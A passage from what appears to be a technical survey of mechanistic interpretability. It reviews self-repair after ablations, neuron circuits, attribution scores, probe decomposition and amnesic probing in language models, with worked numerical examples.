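Later layers often make up for part of what an ablation removes, as with neuron C. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it for whole layers of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct contributions of later layers changed. For attention layers in the middle of the model, the changes in later layers' contributions offset about 70% of the drop in the top token's logit.

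Part of the recovery came from later attention layers, which raised the top token's logit more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower this logit and now lowered it less. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could lead it to develop backup components, but the developers had trained this model without it.

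Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They found incomplete, noisy self-repair in several models. They traced the MLP layers' share of it to a few "erasure" neurons, which cancel the output of earlier components.

These findings are consistent with two explanations. The later component could be a reserve that does nothing until C's signal disappears and then adds 0.4, or it could be a counterweight that always subtracts 0.2 for each unit of C's activation and stops when C does. The table shows the combined contribution of C and the later component in each case, assuming the reserve starts only when C is nearly inactive.

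| C's activation | C alone | C with a reserve | C with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Removing C lowers the logit by 0.6 with either a reserve or a counterweight, so a single ablation can't distinguish them. Halving C's activation can, because it lowers the logit by 0.5 with a reserve and 0.3 with a counterweight. The gradient score also differs. It is 1.0 with a reserve, which doesn't affect the gradient while C is active, and 0.6 with a counterweight.

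Ahmad and colleagues ran the graded version of this test in October 2026. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two neurons between the paired prompts removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. They set these core neurons to a series of activation levels and measured the contributions of 81 later components, which were either neurons or directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks.

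For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed with the dose at a rate reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, whose opposition shrank as the core signal weakened, and the other 16 passed the core signal on. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A reserve that switches on suddenly would not fit such a line. In Gemma 2 9B, neuron 7088 in layer 38 opposed the correct answer before anyone changed the core neurons. Its opposition faded as the dose moved further from its normal value, and eventually the neuron supported the correct answer.

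Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present. If that holds for C, then 0.6 is its net effect in the intact model, not an underestimate, and the direct contribution of 1.0 leaves out the counterweight. The evidence is good for this task, but they tested only one. They picked the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to other components is weak evidence about the rest of the model. The two new doses lay between the fitted ones, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is exactly linear.

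Ablating one neuron at a time can also be misleading when several neurons have the same effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that, after "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is zero if the two are identical. They switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for a few broadly influential ones. The divergence was then 0.06 with all six neurons left on and 4.56 with all six off. But when they removed any one of the six, it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so a ranking based on single ablations would have missed the whole group. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

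### Sparse circuits of neurons

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for a behaviour. Until recently, most researchers thought circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful, so they preferred sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that two choices had made neurons look worse than they are.

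They used four kinds of sentence that test subject–verb agreement, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each. They scored every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B on the training pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. On the held-out pairs, they set all other neurons to their average activations and computed

faithfulness = (difference with only the circuit − difference with everything ablated) / (original difference − difference with everything ablated)

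Here "difference" is the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect verb. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the behaviour. The opposite test, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Its formula is the same except for the first term, and a good circuit scores near 0, since nothing outside it should be able to produce the behaviour.

The first change was to use neurons instead of coordinates of the MLP block's output. This gave a hundredfold reduction, but neurons scored by integrated gradients were still somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features. Switching to RelP removed that difference. The earlier circuit of about 200 neurons is nearly perfect on both measures, and finding it took one backward pass instead of ten. RelP kept its advantage when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without matched prompts and used a baseline of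 zero, which matters for behaviours that don't have natural prompt pairs.

RelP's advantage may be smaller for larger components. On a public benchmark that scores connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and an ordinary gradient method had the same average error, 0.08.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

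### Direct and total scores in a syntactic circuit

The October 2026 study of pythia-1b by Yao and colleagues shows how much a neuron's score depends on whether it includes effects that pass through later MLP layers. They scored neurons by RelP on 400 pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Their main score, called direct, stops the gradient from passing through any other MLP block. They then let the gradient through those blocks to get a total score.

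The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. Even so, the two sets of 1,024 accounted for similar shares of the agreement behaviour in the fully trained model when combined with the relevant attention heads, about 98% under the direct score and 95% under the total score. The lower-ranked neurons are probably interchangeable to some extent, so a researcher can trust the top of such a list more than the rest.

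The "direct" score here includes paths through attention, which the formula for direct contributions leaves out. Without those paths, the most important neurons in this circuit would score zero. Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject and strengthen the signal that it is plural. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the last position, where the other eight neurons turn it into a preference for one verb form. Some of these eight work against the correct form.

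They tested the circuit on 192 new pairs with two measures, where the gap is the average lead of the correct verb in log-probability:

necessity = (gap − gap with the circuit at average activations) / gap

sufficiency = (gap − gap with the partner prompt's activations in the circuit) / (gap − gap on the partner prompt)

The original gap was 3.48. Setting the circuit to its average activations reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Copying in the activations from the partner prompt changed it to −2.29, compared with the partner prompt's own gap of −3.48, a sufficiency of 83%. Replacing the same head and all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions under study, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised these figures only slightly, to 83% and 88%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit scored 73% and 82%. Yao and colleagues made several choices by hand when building the circuit,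 such as adding some neurons found with another method, so a different team might end up with a slightly different set.

The choice of baseline made little difference in this study. Using zero or the partner prompt as the baseline gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 were shared. This is probably because the prompts include both singular and plural subjects and the score always measures support for the correct verb. A neuron like B, which always favours " are", scores +1.5 on plural prompts and −1.4 on singular ones, so its average is only 0.05. Integrated gradients and RelP shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

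### Scoring methods for neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores without choosing a task in advance. For each score, they found the top five neurons in every layer on each of a million prompts, then grouped neurons that kept appearing together into "communities" of 2 to 128. They then measured coverage, the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one community passed the removal and retention tests described earlier. As a control, they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer.

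| Score used to pick neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the lead over the second prediction | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
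| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Choosing the most active neurons did no better than shuffling, even after weighting activation by the size of each neuron's output weights. Activation still adds information to a gradient, because a neuron with a large gradient contributes nothing on a prompt where it is inactive. The comparison somewhat favours the winning score, activation times gradient, because the tests measure how the model's predictions change when neurons are set to zero, which is close to what that score estimates. The comparison shows which score best finds neurons that affect the output, which may not be the best score for finding neurons that encode a concept.

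### NEAT

Gradient scores explain a particular output on a particular prompt. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, wanted one score for a whole concept, such as hate speech. They run 2,000 hateful sentences through GPT-2 large, average the vectors in the last layer, and feed this single "concept vector" into the model as if it were a token. They then set each neuron to zero in turn and compute

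score = Σ | log-probability of the word without the neuron − log-probability with it |

The sum is over a list of words that represent the concept. For GPT-2 large, the method takes about 184,000 runs, one per neuron. Testing every neuron on every sentence would take 369 million.

NEAT removes neurons but doesn't measure their total effects, because it passes the output of the neuron's own layer straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, skipping all later layers. A neuron like A would score close to zero. Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the effect, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as high as one that promotes them. NEAT also takes the concept vector from the last layer but inserts it at the first, where the model never receives such vectors in normal use.

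To test the method, Kavuri and colleagues removed the top ten neurons for hate speech and had the model predict the last word of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct word fell to about 0.000005, compared with 0.1 when they removed neurons chosen by an earlier method. They took this as proof that the neurons represent hate speech. But judging by the figures, the correct word typically dropped to around 15,000th place in a vocabulary of about 50,000, which looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of one concept. They didn't test the model on ordinary sentences or try removing random neurons, and the ten sentences came from the 2,000 they had used to choose the neurons.

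The gender experiment is more convincing because removing two different sets of neurons had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not produce. Removing 11 "male" neurons lowered the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. Removing 11 "female" neurons did the reverse. But after either removal, the model chose one gender for nearly every biography, so the neurons may raise the logits of words like "he" or "she" regardless of what the text is about.

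### Neurons chosen for their large effects

One objection to all this work is that researchers choose neurons for their large effects and then report that the effects are large. This is a problem partly because luck inflates the highest scores, as it does in a search for concept neurons. Testing the chosen neurons on new prompts removes this bias, and the two agreement studies used held-out pairs to do so. Shilov and colleagues ran the most extensive test, checking the communities from their main search on about ten million new prompts, and 10.3% of the communities passed.

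A large effect on new prompts could still reflect general damage, as it may in NEAT's hate-speech test. Researchers can check for this by removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers and comparing the effects. For the six "an" neurons, Shilov and colleagues used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the six plus four broadly influential ones, gave a median of 0.053.

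Random neurons are a weak baseline, however, because most neurons do little on any given prompt. A stronger baseline would use neurons that are just as active, or that matter on many other prompts. The shuffled communities come closer because they contain the same neurons in different combinations, and they still covered 2.91% of prompts. Nearly a third of the best score's coverage could therefore come from neurons that are influential in general, rather than from the particular groups the method found.

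## Measuring contributions to a concept that has no output word

A model can detect a concept without outputting a word for it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues "The platform". The model's next word may be a harmless "removed". Splitting the logit of "removed" among the neurons explains that word, but not how the model recognised the abuse. Toxicity has no pair of tokens that could stand in for it, as " are" and " is" could for plural and singular in the invented example.

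A linear probe can take the place of the missing word. A researcher trains it to predict the concept label from the residual stream at some layer, which gives a direction and a score:

probe score = stream · probe direction + b

### Splitting a probe score by neuron

Because the stream is a running sum, the probe score is a sum too, with one term for each neuron:

contribution to the probe score = activation × (output weights · probe direction)

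This is the logit formula with the probe direction in place of a token's unembedding vector, as if the vocabulary had an extra token for the concept. The dot product is the neuron's alignment with the probe, which is how much one unit of its activation adds to the score. Only neurons at the probe's position, in the same layer or earlier, contribute directly. The rest of the score comes from attention heads, the starting vector and biases.

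The final normalisation doesn't affect the probe's score if the probe takes the raw stream as input. However, software sometimes returns the last layer's stream after normalisation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes this problem in a Pythia model, where the probe used the normalised vector but the ablation changed the vector before normalisation. Splitting that probe's score into contributions would again require the gain and scale.

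A sparse probe could split its weight between the identical neurons C and E in any proportion. Here the model's output weights determine the alignment, so if C and E also have the same output weights, their contributions are equal. The researcher still has to choose the probe direction.

Suppose a probe for plural subjects has the direction (0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.15). Neuron A's output weights were (1, 1, 0, −2), so its alignment is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Neuron C's were (1, −1, 0, 0), which gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If B has an alignment of 0 and D of −0.2, the mean contributions are:

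| Neuron | Alignment with the probe | Plural subject | Singular subject | Contrast | Contrast in logit(" are") − logit(" is") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.52 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.4 | 0.38 | −0.76 |

Neuron A now ranks first, although it adds nothing directly to the logits. B, the largest contributor to the logit difference on plural prompts, drops out of the ranking. D is active on singular subjects and lowers the plural score there, so it helps the probe distinguish singular from plural subjects even though it pushes the logits toward the wrong verb.

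The contrasts are easiest to interpret when the probe direction is the difference between the average stream with the concept and the average without it. On the data used for those averages, the gap between the two groups' mean scores equals the squared length of the direction. All the components' contrasts add up to this gap, so each is a share of a known total, though some shares may be negative.

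*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same algebra to divide the difference between a probe's scores for two relations among attention heads and the tokens they attend to. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) applies it to MLP neurons before and after DPO, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons, depending on the model, contributed less to a toxicity probe's score, and the rest contributed more. The change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with its alignment with the probe, so the training didn't simply switch off the neurons that pointed most strongly towards toxicity.

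### Concept-Targeted Attribution

The formula above measures only direct contributions. Concept-Targeted Attribution, which Palit and colleagues published in August 2026, also measures effects that pass through other components before reaching the probe.

The method uses sparse features instead of neurons. A separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, approximates the MLP blocks with features, each of which can add to the output of its own layer and later ones. The method works back from a target through these features, holding the attention weights, normalisation scales and nonlinearities fixed, much as RelP does. This produces a graph of features and their connections, which the researchers cut down to the features that account for 80% of the effect. The graph is a concept graph if the target is the probe score, or a token graph if the target is the next token's logit.

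Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and "reasoning" in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. By reasoning they mean questions that require several linked facts. Each probe direction was the difference between the average residual streams of positive and negative examples at the last token, from a balanced set of 10,000 examples with a fifth held out. They generally placed the probe where the average score on positive examples rose most steeply from one layer to the next.

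They built both graphs for each prompt, then removed the features found only in the concept graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table gives the mean probe score in Gemma and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose top next token changed.

| Concept and layer | Nothing removed | Concept graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
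| Sentiment, 21 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning, 15 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Toxicity gave the clearest result. Removing about 190 concept-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any top token. Removing about 347 token-only features changed every top token but barely changed the score.

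For truthfulness, removing the concept-only features lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the tokens. Removing the features that appear in both graphs had a much larger effect. The reasoning score was negative on every test prompt, so that experiment shows which features kept the score below zero, not how the model comes to represent reasoning.

In Llama, the toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10, again with no changed tokens. The truthfulness score stayed at 0.11. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and its graphs had about 11 concept-only features, so there was hardly a concept direction to explain.

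The sentiment score in Llama went from −0.47 to +2.40, passing zero and ending up five times as far away on the other side, although Palit and colleagues describe this as the correct movement towards zero. If the contributions are additive, the removed features contributed −2.87 and everything else contributed +2.40. In that case, the original score was the small sum of two large opposing contributions, and the method removed mainly the negative one.

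The graphs are more informative about what the probes measure. Two features in Gemma's first layer account for much of the toxicity score. One responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, and each shifts the predicted score by more than 17 points. Palit and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences about the same topic to isolate the intent to harm. But the sentences in each pair also differ in wording, and the probe seems to rely heavily on that difference.

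The most informative sentiment feature appears in 87 of 100 prompts and is about equally active on positive and negative ones, so it probably marks the text as a film review. A leading truthfulness feature responds to place names, which are common in the statements about cities that made up part of the data. A validation accuracy of 80% or 90% would not have revealed this.

### Features chosen for their target

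Palit and colleagues sorted the features by whether they affected the probe score or a token's logit, and then ablated them. Features chosen for one target should affect that target more, so the ablations support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that "knowing and saying recruit mechanistically distinct and causally separable circuits".

The four invented neurons would give the same pattern. Removing A lowers the probe score on plural prompts by 1.6 but has no direct effect on the logits. Removing B lowers the logit difference by 1.5 but doesn't change the probe score. Someone who tested only A and B might infer that separate circuits produce the probe score and the logit difference, although C contributes to both.

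In Gemma, features shared with the token graph made up 46% to 60% of each concept graph. For toxicity, removing these shared features lowered the probe score more than removing the concept-only ones. The 80% cut-off also exaggerates the separation between the graphs, since a feature just below it in one graph counts as absent from that graph. If a token graph includes features from layers above the probe, those features can't affect the probe score.

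Still, the experiment is a useful check on the method. The graphs come from an approximation of the model with several parts held fixed, and their predictions about what removal would do were mostly right. The paper reports no control with random features, though, and a change in the top token is a coarse measure, because probabilities can shift a good deal without changing which token comes first. Palit and colleagues give the number of prompts as 50 per concept. With 50 prompts, seeing no changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (Figures such as 25% and 67% are impossible with exactly 50 prompts, so the number behind some results must differ.)

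In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a test with random controls and groups of equal size. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true, and split a truth probe's score at layer 20 into contributions from sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, ignoring activations, and separately using the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False"). The top 100 features in each ranking shared 12 features, against 0.6 expected by chance.

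| 16 features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe score, using activations | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Choosing features by alignment alone worked poorly because alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, and removing 16 features chosen using both alignment and activations changed nearly as many.

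Features chosen for a probe can therefore have a large effect on the output. In this task the answer words express the concept, which may be why the result differs from the one for toxicity. Whether the features that encode a concept also affect the output seems to depend on the concept and the prompt.

A feature's effect on the probe score still predicted its effect on the answer poorly. The 16 features most aligned with the probe changed the probe score about three times as much as the 16 that ranked high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues tested only one main probe, in one layer of one model.

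### When the probe gives the only answer

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) is an extreme case of this dependence on the probe. Blicharz and Grunwald looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written from human-written text, without training BERT for the task (hence "frozen"). Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in each layer's output at a special first position, or 9,216 across 12 layers, not units inside the MLP blocks.

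For each of six text generators, an L1 probe selected between 53 and 92 of these numbers. A separate L2 probe used all 9,216 and classified between 90.5% and 98.8% of texts correctly. The researchers then replaced the selected numbers for a human-written text with those from an AI-written one and checked whether the L2 probe's classification changed.

In one example, the probe gave a human-written news article a 0.7% chance of being AI-written. After Blicharz and Grunwald copied in 62 numbers from an AI-written article, the chance rose to 65.4%, an increase of about 5.6 in the probe score. Across the six generators, though, copying AI values into human-written texts changed only 1.07% to 8.15% of the probe's answers, compared with 0.08% to 0.79% for random sets of the same size. Copying human values into AI-written texts changed 0.65% to 5.74% of the answers.

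This looks like the patching that researchers use to measure total effects, but BERT never runs again after the change. Altering a number in layer 3 has no effect on layer 4. The only thing that responds is the probe, and because the probe is linear, a researcher could calculate the result in advance:

change in probe score = Σ probe weight × (copied value − original value)

The experiment therefore measures how much the L2 probe relies on the selected numbers. It can't show how BERT uses them, and BERT itself doesn't classify text by authorship, so it has no such output for the numbers to explain. One would also expect these numbers to have a larger effect than random ones, since the L1 probe had selected them for separating the two kinds of text.

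Replacing the selected numbers with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Blicharz and Grunwald call the signal "easy to inject, hard to erase". The figures support "hard to erase" better than "easy to inject", because at least 91% of answers survived the copying. New probes restricted to the 45 to 62 numbers that the L1 probe selected most consistently reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, which is better evidence that the selected numbers carry the signal.

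### Accurate probes with unhelpful directions

Splitting a probe score says nothing about whether the model uses the probe direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how an accurate probe can have a direction that the model ignores. They studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes or no. When one measures the stream along axes on which its values are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each axis is

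weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of an L2 penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one axis has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant axis dominates the probe direction. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

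Emneby and colleagues tested probe directions using the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. They copied the value along a probe's direction from one person's name to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the first person's. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised one. But copying along its direction left the predicted decade as far from the first person's as no intervention did, with an error of 13.7. The penalised probe's direction reduced this error to 7.1, and a direction optimised for the intervention itself reduced it to 6.4.

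They scored the probes on the same data they used to fit them, so the unpenalised probe's accuracy in Llama may partly reflect overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a toy transformer for which they had listed every possible input up to a fixed length.

Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe with several penalty strengths. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength, but the 30 highest-weighted features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with those under no penalty (Jaccard index 0.07). Splitting the unpenalised probe's score would give contributions that add up exactly to that score, but the model doesn't use the score, and the probe's accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

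Under a very strong penalty, the regression formula approaches a difference between averages, as in Concept-Targeted Attribution. This difference avoids large weights on nearly constant axes, but it includes anything else that differs between the two groups of text, such as swear words. Emneby and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty makes the direction less useful for interventions. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions rather than by accuracy. Measuring that effect requires an output that the concept should change.

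### Models with a built-in concept layer

Another option is to train the model with concept directions from the start. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens one block at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix. The model learns a direction for each of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and for each of a larger set of unlabelled concepts that it finds by itself.

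At each position, small networks compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept. The layer then splits the final vector into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The unembedding matrix is linear, so each logit splits in the same way:

logit = Σ concept activation × (concept direction · unembedding vector) + remainder · unembedding vector

This has the same form as the neuron formula, with concepts in place of neurons. For the harassment report, it would give how much a toxicity concept adds to the logit of "removed", even though "removed" isn't a toxic word. It wouldn't show which neurons made the toxicity concept active.

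The split is exact for any set of directions, including random ones, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Training has to make the split meaningful by matching the activations of labelled concepts to their labels and discouraging the model from relying on the remainder.

On held-out text, the concepts accounted for an average of 87.6% of the logits, measured by the absolute sizes of the three parts. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. A language model rated how well each label matches the tokens its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The loss in capability seems moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

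Labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose activation also carries information about gender. The formula would still correctly measure the activation's contribution to a logit, but part of that contribution would be due to gender.

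## Why a neuron can pass one test and fail the other

In the invented example, neuron A separates plural from singular subjects perfectly but adds nothing directly to the choice between " are" and " is". Neuron B adds more to " are" on plural prompts than the other three, yet its activation barely depends on the subject. A neuron's activation may or may not differ with the concept, and changing the neuron may or may not move the output, which gives four combinations:

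| | Moves the output | Doesn't move the output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differs with the concept | C and D | A, if no later component responds to it |
| Activation doesn't differ | B | Most neurons |

A neuron that detects a concept well may have no effect on an output because the model doesn't use the neuron's information for that output. This is true of neuron A if no later neuron responds to it. A could still matter to another output. For example, a signal that the subject is plural helps the model choose "their" later in the sentence, even if it doesn't influence the verb.

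When several neurons carry the same signal, one of them can show no effect even though the model uses the signal. For example, neuron E, a copy of C, has a perfect AUROC but no effect if its output weights favour neither verb. Or suppose C and E both feed a later neuron that is fully active when either of them is. Removing only C or only E then changes nothing, but removing both has an effect, much as with the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

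Neuron B is the reverse case. It pushes the output towards " are" by a constant amount, whatever the subject is. This counts as moving the output when B's activation is compared with a baseline of zero, but hardly counts when the baseline is B's average activation.

Neuron D passes both tests, but with opposite signs. Amplifying this "singular neuron" to get more singular verbs would produce fewer, because it raises the logit of " are". The suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium have the same mismatch, since they are most active when the tokens they suppress are likely.

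### Encoded and used information

When a probe could predict a property from a model's activations, researchers often assumed that the model used the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this assumption on BERT by removing the property and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as the part of speech, from the vector that BERT uses to predict a word.
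2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Have BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

Removing anything from the vectors might do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the table, all figures except the number of directions are percentages. BERT's accuracy with unaltered vectors was 94%.

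| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
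| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes predicted both phrase boundaries and part of speech well, with about the same accuracy, but removing phrase boundaries did no damage while removing part of speech did a lot. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero. This is weak evidence by itself, because there are only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

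In this test the word to predict was visible in BERT's input, but information about phrase boundaries seems to help a little when BERT has to guess the word from context. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. The researchers also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which changing the final vectors can't reveal.

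The method's main weakness is that it removes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments. For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the property did, so the drop in performance was not evidence that BERT used the property. They then tried two methods that remove only about one direction per label. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vector for a label and the average for all the others. LEACE is a related method that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property.

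With these methods, removing fine parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4% (mean projection) or 71.0% (LEACE), while removing random directions left it near 94%. So BERT does use part of speech, but much of the original drop to 12.3% came from removing other information as well. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries. The original finding about phrase boundaries is less exposed to this problem, since removing too much would make an unused property look used, not the reverse.

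Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, asked the same question about single neurons. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in a layer's output for each word, mostly in a multilingual version of BERT. They compared three ways to rank neurons for attributes such as tense and gender. The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking adds one neuron at a time to a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations. The third ranking uses no probe and orders neurons by how much their average activation differs between values of the attribute.

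As a test of detection, they trained classifiers on only the top neurons of each ranking. For small groups, the Gaussian ranking gave the best accuracy, and the ranking by averages usually came behind the other two. As a test of use, they changed the top neurons and recorded the word that the model then predicted. Setting neurons to zero did little, and in layer 2 about 400 of the 768 could usually go without any change in the output. So they shifted the activations instead:

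new activation = old activation + step × (average for the other value − average for this value)

The step was largest for the top-ranked neuron. A shift succeeds if it changes only the attribute, for example by turning "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded for 37% of words, while setting the same 50 to zero succeeded for none. The next table gives the success rate in the last layer at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, and the number of neurons shifted.

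| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

The Gaussian ranking, the best for detection with few neurons, comes last here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The test favours the ranking by averages, because the shift is proportional to the difference in averages and this ranking picks the neurons with the largest differences. That bias makes the ranking's lead hard to interpret. The failure of zeroing still shows that a neuron can carry information about gender without being needed for the output.

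More recent evidence also suggests that the difference is one of degree. Tiwari and colleagues, who split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features, repeated their test using half of the statements to rank the features and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. Removing 28 features that ranked high for both the probe and the output changed 12.2% of the model's answers. Removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%, while removing random features changed 1.0%.

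### Reading a concept and writing it

Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that best detects it may be the wrong one to change. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, study this in image classifiers. For each concept they look for two directions. The decoding direction gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The encoding direction is the one along which the activations move when the concept becomes stronger or weaker. They start from a simple model:

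activations = α × signal direction + β × distractor direction

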